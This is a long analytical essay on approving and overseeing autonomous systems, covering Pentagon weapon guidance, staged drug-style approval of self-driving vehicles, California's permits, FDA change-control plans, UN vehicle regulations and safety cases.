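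Practice lags behind the guidance. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The office responsible for training people in the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The three uncertain answers are still a concern, because monitoring is how a force would discover that an opponent had changed the conditions.

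Pressure to field weapons quickly may weaken the link between approval and context. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed in September 2026. The memorandum forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also tells them to reuse one another's test results for commanders who face the same threat, and to grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible, and delay also creates risk for a base under drone attack. But two bases can face the same drone in very different surroundings. A system that worked safely in an empty desert may meet police helicopters, hobby drones and airliners near a city, and reviewers would have to treat that difference as a material change.

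Britain's Ministry of Defence sets its rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the November 2024 version sets the standard as "appropriate human oversight". Wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. Such wording can apply to very different weapons, which a fixed rule about button presses or decision time could not, but it gives testers no pass condition. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and the authority to refuse. Whether their oversight was appropriate depends on what information a person needs, and a test plan would have to specify that for each weapon.

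### Limits of target, place and duration

Commanders can make a weapon's context more predictable by limiting where and for how long it searches. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, and a weapon mistakes 1% of them for military ones. If it searches 5 square kilometres for one hour, it will meet 0.1 civilian vehicles on average and attack one per 1,000 missions. If it searches 100 square kilometres for a day, it will meet 48 on average and attack about one every two missions. The tighter limits reduce the expected harm by a factor of 480 with the same classifier.

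A weapon, like a robotaxi, can also keep to limits on place and time more reliably than it can recognise what is around it. The 1996 mine rules already use time as a limit. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Jamming satellite navigation may cause the weapon to misjudge its position, and jamming communications may cut it off from its operator. The weapon's clock still works in both cases, so a time limit is more dependable than an area limit or a requirement to get further instructions.

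*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a short period and a small area containing nothing civilian. The paper argues that such an attack might need no direct human oversight, since artillery could lawfully shell the same trench without anyone making further judgements as the shells fall. The comparison works well for distinguishing soldiers from civilians but is weaker for surrender, because a drone with a camera, unlike a shell, may record a soldier putting down his weapon before it attacks. Limits on place and duration do not settle how well the drone must recognise surrender.

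A restriction on targets would remove that problem if it excluded people altogether. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that, after a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the Committee again called for both bans and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

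The conference did not adopt such limits. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any one state can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. For now, each country therefore decides how large an area its autonomous weapons may search, for how long, and for which targets.

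## Approval in stages, and again after each change

The Pentagon approves autonomous weapons in stages, and again after a substantial change. London and Danks proposed a similar arrangement for autonomous vehicles, modeled on drug approval. Before the FDA approves a drug, the maker tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few people and then on many. The approval covers particular illnesses, and the maker must keep reporting side effects afterwards.

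According to London and Danks, drugs and driving systems both enter complicated environments that keep changing, and nobody knows exactly when or why they work. Doctors may learn only after years of use that a drug harms people who also take another medicine, and an operator may not discover that its cars misread a local road marking until it reaches its third city. Approval in stages limits how many people are exposed while such problems are still being discovered.

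### The ensemble

The brake standard applies to a vehicle. London and Danks would instead approve what they call an ensemble of hardware, software, and the models and constraints that specify where the system should work. The models and constraints list the environments the vehicle may enter, the contexts it must recognise there, how much variation it must handle, and which behaviour belongs to which context.

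In London and Danks's example, a delivery truck that serves only a few depots and one that delivers to any address in a city can have identical hardware and software. London and Danks count them as two ensembles because the city truck has to recognise many more contexts, though a vehicle regulator would see one product. Evidence about the depot truck therefore doesn't justify approving the city truck.

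An ensemble can also become unsafe without any change to the truck or its software. If a school opens beside the depot route, for example, the constraints no longer describe the route correctly. London and Danks would have the regulator re-evaluate the ensemble whenever any part of it changes, including the places where the truck may go. Developers can therefore also fix a fault by rerouting the truck to avoid a junction it handles badly.

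### Three stages of testing

Early-phase testing takes place in simulation and on closed sites. It is exploratory, since London and Danks don't assume that developers can list the contexts without testing. Testers of the depot truck might leave pallets in its lane, close part of the route and make the rain heavier until the truck starts to miss things. The developers feed the results into a model that predicts which conditions will degrade the truck's performance, then adjust the truck or its permitted conditions. The stage ends when they believe the truck can recognise and handle the contexts they expect. They must also be able to give the regulator full information about every part of the ensemble, including the assumptions behind it.

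In transitional testing, the truck drives on real roads under close monitoring. Testing starts in ideal conditions and adds traffic, bad weather and unfamiliar situations step by step. Testers choose trips that expose the truck to particular contexts. They learn whether it handles the expected contexts outside the test site, and they discover contexts nobody had expected. The stage ends when the developers believe, and the regulator agrees, that the truck can operate independently in its designated area.

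London and Danks leave the threshold for that agreement to the usual methods of regulators, such as deliberation and public comment. A statistic that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, could inform it. The probability that the next situation will be of a kind the truck has never met is roughly

$$P_{new} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of situations recorded so far and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the truck has recorded 10,000 situations, and 20 kinds have occurred once. The chance that the next situation is new is then about 0.2%. At 500 situations a day, the truck would meet something new about once a day, which is probably too often to remove the supervisor. The estimate holds only while the route and its traffic stay the same, and someone has to decide which situations count as the same kind.

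Confirmatory testing checks whether the truck recognises and handles the range of contexts in its area, and measures how reliably it does so in uncontrolled conditions. At first, trained engineers supervise the truck, record each time they intervene and look for the cause. If they change the truck as a result, it may have to repeat some transitional or confirmatory tests. London and Danks set no end point for this stage. They compare it to the years of monitoring that follow a drug's approval, and don't specify when a company could start selling the vehicle.

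The terms in their 2017 article were more medical. Rea, in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, lists its phases as "pre-clinical trials" in simulation, "in-human" studies with trained human co-pilots in a few real environments, and then monitored driving under permits, with restrictions eased as the system met its goals.

### The proposed regulator

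The regulator's three main powers would be to keep vehicles off the market until they met benchmarks for safety and reliability, monitor their performance after approval, and require changes to vehicles it had already approved. It could also compel a company to disclose all its design, development and testing data about an ensemble, but would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

The power to keep vehicles off the market would be the largest change in the United States. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. The power to require disclosure would also be new. A brake inspector needs to know only whether the car stopped in time, but London and Danks want the regulator to understand why a vehicle performs as it does, because that understanding justifies trusting the vehicle in places where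 nobody has tested it.

London and Danks expect the regulator to learn from every application. Over time it could design its own simulations and road tests and share them with developers, who are unlikely to share anything with each other. This would be useful, but it is hard to do while keeping each company's information secret. A test scenario based on one company's worst failure shows its competitors where that company had trouble, and London and Danks don't explain what the regulator should share and what it should keep secret.

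### How well the comparison with drugs holds

A doctor normally decides whether an approved drug suits a particular patient, as London and Danks note when they compare confirmatory testing to prescription by trained people who know a drug's risks and proper uses. The doctor is identifying the context, which an autonomous vehicle has to do for itself. A supervising engineer can do this during the tests. Once the engineer leaves, the operator still chooses the city and the hours, but nobody checks each situation before the car acts in it. Approval of a driverless car therefore needs stronger evidence than approval of a prescription drug used under similar uncertainty, a difference London and Danks don't discuss.

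Drugs also stay the same. A tablet sold today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, so evidence about it accumulates over years of use, whereas a driving system may change every few weeks. London and Danks partly answer this objection by requiring a new evaluation after any change to the ensemble, but they don't say how large the evaluation should be. Repeating all three stages for every release would make it hard for a company to correct a dangerous fault quickly. But if the company decided which tests to repeat, the regulator would have little control over which versions were on the road.

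Software has some advantages over a drug. An engineer can run the old and new versions through the same simulated junction a thousand times, whereas a patient can't take two drugs in identical circumstances. An operator can also withdraw a bad version from a whole fleet within hours or days.

Consent is a more serious difficulty. People who join a drug trial agree to the risk, but pedestrians and other drivers near a test car do not. Elaine Herzberg, for example, had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests in Tempe. London and Danks accept that this is a legitimate ethical concern, but reply that some testing on public roads is unavoidable because not everything can be learned in a laboratory, and that a regulator able to adjust or stop a test protects the public better than the existing system does. The comparison with the existing system is convincing, but a regulator's power to stop a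 test does not replace the consent of the people exposed to it. Their plan to involve the public in setting benchmarks comes closer to consent, although it gives a say to residents as a group and not to each person put at risk.

London and Danks also admit that more testing and disclosure would slow development. They argue that society accepts this delay for drugs because consumers can't judge the products and mistakes can injure or kill. Buyers can punish the maker of an unreliable phone by choosing another one, but that comes too late for someone an unreliable car has hit. More testing and disclosure might also help developers of good systems, since a cheap system that looked similar but crashed often could turn the public against theirs too.

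When London and Danks wrote, there was too little evidence about how many injuries autonomous cars might prevent for them to estimate the harm from delay. Waymo's own comparison now allows a rough estimate. It implies 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, or one fewer for every 5 million miles. If a regulator had kept a fleet that drives 3.5 million miles a week off the road for six months, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 18 more such crashes. London and Danks don't weigh this harm. But the early stages exist to help a regulator find out whether an applicant will turn out like Waymo or like Uber's test programme of 2018, which it can't know at the start.

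London and Danks call it natural to worry that companies might capture the regulator, so that it comes to serve the industry it oversees, but they do not answer this worry. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, explains why autonomous systems make the danger worse. A propeller maker knows precisely what it has to show, but it is much less clear what counts as safe enough for a complex system, which gives companies more room to lobby. The proposed regulator would be especially exposed because it would set benchmarks case by case and depend on companies for its data. London and Danks also set aside whether a legislature would create such a body. They expect resistance because the costs would fall on a few developers, while the benefits would be spread across everyone who uses the roads.

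### California's permits

California already approves autonomous vehicles in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which also opened the state to heavy autonomous trucks (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). A company that wants to run driverless vehicles needs three permits in turn:

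| Permit | Who supervises | Distance required first, vehicles under about 4.5 tonnes | Distance required first, heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver at the wheel | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Testing without a driver | Remote staff | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
| Deployment without a driver | Remote staff | 50,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles without a driver, as well as the 500,000 with one |

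California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its vehicles under controlled conditions before any test on a public road. Those conditions must resemble each intended operational design domain as closely as practicable. The company itself must then determine that the vehicles are safe enough for the road. Test drivers need a clean record, including no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years, and training that matches the maturity of the system. The company may carry members of the public during tests but may not charge them.

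A deployment permit needs more documents. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to submit the declared domain, a description of what the vehicle does if it leaves that domain, records of collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and a description of its safety case. The department approves the application if the company has supplied everything and has done the testing "necessary to satisfy the department" that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

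The mileage figures measure how much a company has tested, but the rules set no tolerance, such as a maximum number of failures over the 50,000 miles. Even driving that distance without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails fewer than 60 times per million miles, whereas human drivers have about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The miles must cover the whole intended domain, which partly answers London and Danks's complaint about mileage without context, but a company may drive few of them in rare conditions such as heavy rain. Approval therefore depends mostly on the department's judgement of the documents.

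Several parts of the system look much like the proposal. Approval applies to a stated domain, and the department can restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or weather conditions, or require the company to put a person back in the vehicle. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. Local emergency officials can also close an area to autonomous vehicles, and the company must tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This narrows the domain much faster than a permit decision could, although a car that has already stalled may not be able to leave.

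The department has less access to information than London and Danks wanted. The company must describe the "non-proprietary aspects" of its system design, whereas the regulator they proposed would also see the proprietary parts, in confidence. The department may request more information if it needs it to assess safety, and may consult outside experts. The company also chooses most of its own tests, and the rules don't include the benchmarks for each context that London and Danks expected the regulator to develop.

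In California, a company with a deployment permit must apply again before it adds a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, changes the hours of operation, removes a declared restriction, adds a vehicle model or changes the level of automation. For most vehicles, the new application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. The list does not include software updates as such, but a company must make them when safety or a change in traffic law requires it. For vehicles that other people own or lease, the company must also validate these updates fully before release and keep the system off public roads until the vehicle has them.

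California has thus adopted half of the idea of an ensemble. The depot truck needs a new approval if it starts delivering across the city, even if nobody has altered it, but it may not need one if it stays on its route and receives entirely new driving software. The department can still suspend the permit at once if the update added a function that the company had not disclosed.

### What to test again after an update

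A change meant for one context can alter behaviour in others, as the update behind Waymo's school bus recall did. A regulator that required new tests only in the intended context might easily have missed that fault.

When engineers change handwritten software, they can often trace which functions use the changed code and repeat the tests for those. But retraining a pedestrian detector on more night-time images may adjust millions of internal numbers that also determine what it detects at noon. The detector can improve on average and still get worse at detecting people with umbrellas. It is therefore safest to assume that retraining may have affected every context in which the detector is used.

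Repeating every road test for every release would take too long, and crash statistics come too late. It is more practical to run each version through a large fixed set of simulated and recorded situations covering all the approved contexts, then repeat road tests where the results have changed or the simulation is known to be poor. After that, the operator can install the update on a few cars before the rest.

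Road users in a recorded situation can't respond to changes in how the car drives. Suppose, for example, that a cyclist swerved in the recording because the old software moved the car too close. If the new software keeps its distance, the recorded cyclist still swerves, though a real one would have ridden straight on. Testers therefore need simulated road users that respond to the car, and the result depends on how realistic those responses are.

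Smith argues that autonomous systems are so complex that they are hard to judge at a single point in time, and mentions "probation in the field" as one alternative. For software that changes every month, the regulator could approve a company's method for testing and releasing updates, then check that the company follows it. The FDA has adopted a version of this for medical devices.

### Change plans for medical software

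A maker of medical software normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application and the FDA authorises them along with the device, so the maker can carry them out without a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA published final guidance on these plans for devices with AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Makers can use the plans on each of the main routes to the American market, including the one for the riskiest devices.

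A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in pictures from one model of camera, and wants to support a second model later. Its plan might contain the following:

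- The change is to retrain the software on pictures from the second camera. The disease and the patients stay the same.
- The method specifies where the new pictures will come from, who will label them and which ones the developers may not see. The new version must detect at least 90% of cases on each camera, and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy eyes.
- The impact assessment considers what could go wrong, such as worse results on the first camera, and explains how the tests would reveal it.

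If the retrained version passes, the company can release it. If it detects only 86% of cases on the first camera, the company has to keep the old version or try again, even if the new version does well on the second. If the company wants the software to detect glaucoma as well, it has to submit a new application, because the plan covers only diabetic eye disease.

Small losses can add up over a series of updates if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a plan allowed each version's detection rate to be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After five updates, the software could fall from detecting 92% of cases to 87% without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally examined, prevents this.

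A change plan solves much of the problem that London and Danks left open. The regulator examines the tests once, and the company can then correct faults as quickly as software allows. A plan for a robotaxi could list the contexts in the approved domain, set a minimum standard of performance for each, and require the company to withdraw an update if failures on the road exceeded a stated level. Such a plan might have caught the school bus fault, but only if the tests had included a car waiting in front of a stopped bus.

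Driving would still be much harder to cover, because a car's decisions change what happens next and there may be no agreed answer to compare them with. The eye software receives one picture at a time, and specialists can agree on the right answer. The FDA's approach also depends on the maker describing its changes in advance, but many urgent changes to driving software respond to situations nobody foresaw. The guidance is not legally binding, as Knobbe Martens note, so a maker may propose another method. It would still need the agency's authorisation to make significant changes without applying again.

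In principle, the guidance allows a device to keep learning while in use. A plan may include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals. But the maker must specify beforehand what may change, what data will be used, and which test each change has to pass. A device that adjusted itself after every patient, with no check before the adjustment took effect, would not fit such a plan.

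### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 has governed software updates to vehicles since January 2021 in the countries that apply it, including Japan and European Union members. In these countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. An update can change the vehicle after approval, so the regulation sets rules for the maker's procedures and for the vehicle.

The maker needs a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must determine and record whether it affects any function covered by an approval, adds or alters functions, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. An identification number shows which version of the approved software a vehicle carries.

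The vehicle must reject updates that someone has tampered with. It must also have enough power to complete an installation, and if the installation fails, it must return to the old version or enter a safe state. The maker must tell the user what the update changes.

If an update affects an approved function, such as automated lane keeping under Regulation 157, the maker must notify the authority. The authority may decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, or ask for more tests. An update to the music player needs none of this. A retrained camera component is harder to assess, because lane keeping, emergency braking and the parking system may all use it. The maker first judges which approvals are affected, and the authority relies on its audit of the procedures to catch mistakes.

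Regulation 156 is therefore mostly a management-based rule. It requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update matters and record the answer, which California's list of changes does not do for software. But it does not specify which driving situations to test again or what result would be good enough. An FDA change plan must specify the tests and the passing results before the manufacturer releases anything.

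The regulation does not suit a system that keeps learning in use, because it treats an update as a package that takes the software from one version to the next. A car that adjusted its own software while driving would receive no package, and two cars with the same identification number could come to behave differently. A maker can avoid the problem by collecting data from the fleet while leaving the software in the cars unchanged, retraining the software centrally, and sending out the result as an ordinary update. The cars still benefit from experience, and the maker can test each version before anyone drives with it.

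## Safety cases, audits and monitoring in place of pass-or-fail tests

UN Regulation 156 lets an authority audit a manufacturer's procedures for software updates and then rely on them. The UN rules of June 2026 apply the same idea to the whole driving system. The manufacturer argues in a safety case that its system is safe, auditors examine the company, and reports on the system's use on the road help show whether the argument was right.

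### A small safety case

A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. For example, a robotaxi operator in Austin might want to show that its cars are safe around stopped school buses. "Safe" is too vague to support with evidence, so the operator would claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped bus in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The claim assumes a context of one software version, the streets of Austin, and buses with working lights and stop arms.

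The operator thinks of three ways in which a car could pass a bus illegally, and makes a sub-claim about each:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Highest share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| The car rarely misses the bus or its signals | 15,000 recorded encounters without a miss | 1 in 5,000 |
| A car that has recognised the signals rarely drives on too early | 15,000 simulated encounters without a failure | 1 in 5,000 |
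| The car asks a remote assistant in 2% of encounters, and at most 1% of the answers wrongly send it on | Records of past questions, and 300 test questions without a wrong answer | 1 in 5,000 |

The three shares add up to 0.6 encounters in 1,000, which is below the limit. Each test supports its figure with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three figures hold is at least 85%.

A critic points out that the 300 test questions used clear pictures, whereas the cars ask for help mostly when the signals are hard to see. If assistants get 10% of those harder questions wrong, the third share rises to two encounters in 1,000, which alone exceeds the limit for the whole case. Engineers call this kind of objection a defeater. The operator could answer it by testing the assistants on real questions from the road, or by making the car wait whenever it is unsure. The argument also assumes that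 its list of three ways to pass a bus is complete, and another critic might find a fourth.

Unlike a brake test, which only measures a stopping distance, a safety case gives reasons for its conclusion, so a critic can challenge the weakest one before anyone is hurt. But even a sound argument can support a claim that sets too low a standard. A fleet that meets 200 stopped school buses a day and illegally drives past one in 1,000 would break the law about once every five school days. The operator chose that limit, and the method of writing safety cases gives a regulator no way to decide whether to accept it.

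### What UL 4600 and the Safety-Critical Systems Club add

Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, in 2020. It sets out the subjects that a safety case must cover, with long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the maker must either address or give a reason for leaving out. These lists make it harder to forget hazards such as those involving the remote assistants, although they include only what the people who wrote them thought of. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular test.

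The standard also calls for an assessor who is independent of the people who wrote the case, and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim. For example, the robotaxi operator could have someone review recordings of every answer its assistants gave about a school bus. If more than 1% were wrong, the sub-claim would be false and the operator would have to revise the case, even if no car had hit anyone.

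The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, has published assurance objectives for autonomous systems at three levels. The computation objectives cover the learned components, including how developers acquire and control the training data. The architecture objectives cover the rest of the system, such as what the car does if the bus detector fails. The platform objectives cover the whole vehicle in its surroundings. The guidance is most useful for learned components, because it directs attention to the data as well as the code. A reviewer of the Austin case would ask how many of the training images showed stop arms at dusk. Like UL 4600, the guidance leaves others to set the tolerance.

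### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted a UN Regulation and a closely matched global technical regulation on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements as audited safety management, credible test methods, proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, monitoring after deployment and a data recorder.

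In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum that the drafts give less weight to "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than to the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and reports on vehicles in use. His remarks are in the session report on *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The safety management system is the set of procedures a maker uses to find, control and follow up risks over the product's life. Under draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should check that the maker's safety policy covers principles and objectives, the risks at each stage of the product's life, the organisation's structure, evidence of commitment, and ways of involving staff. Such an audit can find problems that no track test can reveal. For example, an auditor could have found the inadequate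 risk assessment and poor supervision of operators at Uber, which investigators blamed for the Tempe crash, without driving the car.

Makers test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than the other two, but its results are useful only if they resemble reality, so the maker has to show that its tools are credible. It might run the same cut-in on a dry track and in the simulator, then compare how the car brakes. A close match supports using the simulator for similar cut-ins on dry roads, but is little evidence that it is accurate in snow.

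The authority can also check the maker's claims itself through track and road trials, which the rules call confirmatory testing. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor consider the safety claims when choosing test scenarios, which could be inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. Testing outside the domain answers part of Koopman and Widen's complaint that older definitions of safety cover only operation within the declared limits. The assessor may also use simulation, within the simulator's capabilities.

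Another proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would require the maker to repeat any confirmatory test in which the assessor found an apparent fault. If the results agree, the maker has to develop a remedy and prove that it works. If they differ, the two sides discuss why and agree on what to do next. This is reasonable for software that may behave differently from run to run, but it leaves more room for negotiation than a brake test, which a car fails if it never stops within 70 metres.

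The safety case brings together the claims, arguments and evidence for a particular driving feature, and the authority reviews it. Monitoring continues after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in its comments on the draft: timely notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. If a maker had wrongly assumed that its cars would rarely stall at dark traffic lights, both the maker and the authority could learn of the mistake from reports on the first power cut.

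Crashes happen too rarely to provide much of this information, so the European Commission has studied warning signs that occur more often. GlobalAutoRegs summarises its test on driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the gap to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance). Because crashes are rare, this indicator would still flag many harmless moments. It is therefore better suited to tracking changes in a fleet's following distance from month to month than to judging a single event.

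The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data so that investigators can establish, for example, whether the system or a person was driving. Under the draft guidance, people with access must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. Without this rule, investigators might depend on the maker's own software to read evidence about its product.

### Function, tolerance and context in the new rules

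The function is now the whole task of driving. Within the declared domain, the system must obey traffic rules, detect and respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to priority vehicles, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic and prevent collisions. It must do this in normal, critical and failure situations. An annex lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). An advocacy group, Sentient Futures, had proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

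These duties are recognisable functions, but the word "unreasonable" still needs interpreting. Under one British proposal for the guidance, a car does not disrupt traffic unreasonably merely because others must adapt to it, as they do when it joins a motorway or waits to turn. A car that blocks a fire engine for 40 minutes clearly does, and an assessor has to judge the cases in between.

The tolerance has changed most. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, contrasts the draft's approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". The UN Regulation asks for a system free from unreasonable risk. It also asks, in words quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), for safety that is, "as a general concept", "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The two tests can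 give different results. A system could match a careful driver overall and still have an easily corrected fault around school buses that a regulator might consider an unreasonable risk.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a shared idea of safety and risk to set expectations. Attempts to define unreasonable risk show how hard it is to provide one. A proposal from SAE International would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if, given its frequency and severity, it presents an unreasonable risk within the domain. Frequency and severity are the right criteria, but the definition is circular because it doesn't specify what combination of the two would be too much.

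Companies therefore develop their own criteria. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo researchers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe the decision to deploy as an assessment of the remaining risk, and they propose criteria for the review that precedes that decision. A maker's criteria are a sensible place to start, although the maker also has the strongest interest in meeting them.

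The comparison with a human driver is just as open to interpretation. Under draft guidance from July 2026, makers explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach is presumed better than another. One maker could show that its system avoids as many simulated crashes as a model of an attentive driver, while another could have driving examiners score its system's behaviour on the road. Both would be making the comparison the regulation calls for, but their results would not show which car was safer.

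The maker sets the context by declaring the operational design domain. Another Commission proposal lists four things that can help an assessor judge whether the tests cover that domain: the operating environment, the required behaviours, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to the proposal, no single one of them is enough. For example, a thousand scenarios in rain may never include a police officer's hand signals, and a system may be tested on every required behaviour only in dry weather.

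Drafting problems have widened these gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom reported that the UN Regulation contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. The drafting group has also listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions don't address. That is a serious omission, since a Waymo car passed a school bus in January because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final amendments in the second phase.

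### Two agreements and two dates

The UN Regulation will count as adopted and become law on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the governments concerned object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the text on 30 July 2026, which began a six-month period for objections. The Department for Transport also expects early 2027. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in "roughly one month", and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* repeats that estimate, but it is wrong for the UN Regulation.

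The number also remained provisional in July, when it appeared in the official notice in brackets, as "[185]". Working papers from October already call the text UN Regulation No. 185 and the matching text GTR No. 26.

UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval. An authority in a country that applies the regulation examines a driving system and grants or refuses approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the result. A government may opt out by giving notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it. Recognition covers only the vehicle's approval, so a country can still decide under its own traffic law where driverless cars may operate.

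GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that suits countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. The vote itself establishes the regulation, with no six-month wait. But it creates duties for governments, and carmakers have to follow it only where a government has put it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing.

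### The United States, Britain and China

The American government supported the new rules but has not made them binding on carmakers. NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. A company could follow future guidance on safety cases without any federal official approving its case before the cars go into service. Within California, state permits partly make up for the lack of federal approval.

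In 2026, NHTSA asked to extend federal crash reporting for three more years, with changes that it says reduce the burden and focus on critical safety information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged, whether the car had left its domain, and whether a remote assistant was involved. The mileage figures would let researchers calculate crash rates for every operator, not just for Waymo.

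Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the whole process in three stages, but the government has not finished the rules under it. First, the vehicle goes through type approval, which will also cover its driving system once the UN Regulation is in force. A minister then authorises the vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. Afterwards, a regulator monitors the fleet and can impose sanctions, and the minister must report on the fleet's performance every year.

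In June 2026, the Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles for the minister's decision. They include obeying the Highway Code, adapting to weather, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within design limits. The draft uses careful and competent human drivers as the standard and gives no numerical target. The department argues that small British trials can't produce enough data, that police records vary in quality between areas, and that crash figures become available only after the decision.

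A simple calculation supports its point about data. A trial of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover about 1.8 million miles in a year. With no serious crashes, the trial would show only that the serious-crash rate was below about 1.6 per million miles. That upper limit is more than seven times the human rate implied by Waymo's American benchmark for crashes with serious injury or death. A numerical standard would therefore not help much with the first authorisations, though it could help with the annual reports once fleets are larger.

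The department also rejects a standard higher than careful and competent driving, partly because industry said nobody could define or measure one. But its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. It proposes to define the standard through observable behaviours, and its driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner, which at least gives testers a specific group of people they could observe.

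China keeps more of the traditional performance standard. It has drawn up a mandatory national standard with standardised test scenarios. In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that China's rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. A maker can prepare for a known scenario and learn whether it passed, and laboratories can compare results. The scenarios can't cover everything the car will meet, so the rest of the framework still has to deal with untested situations.

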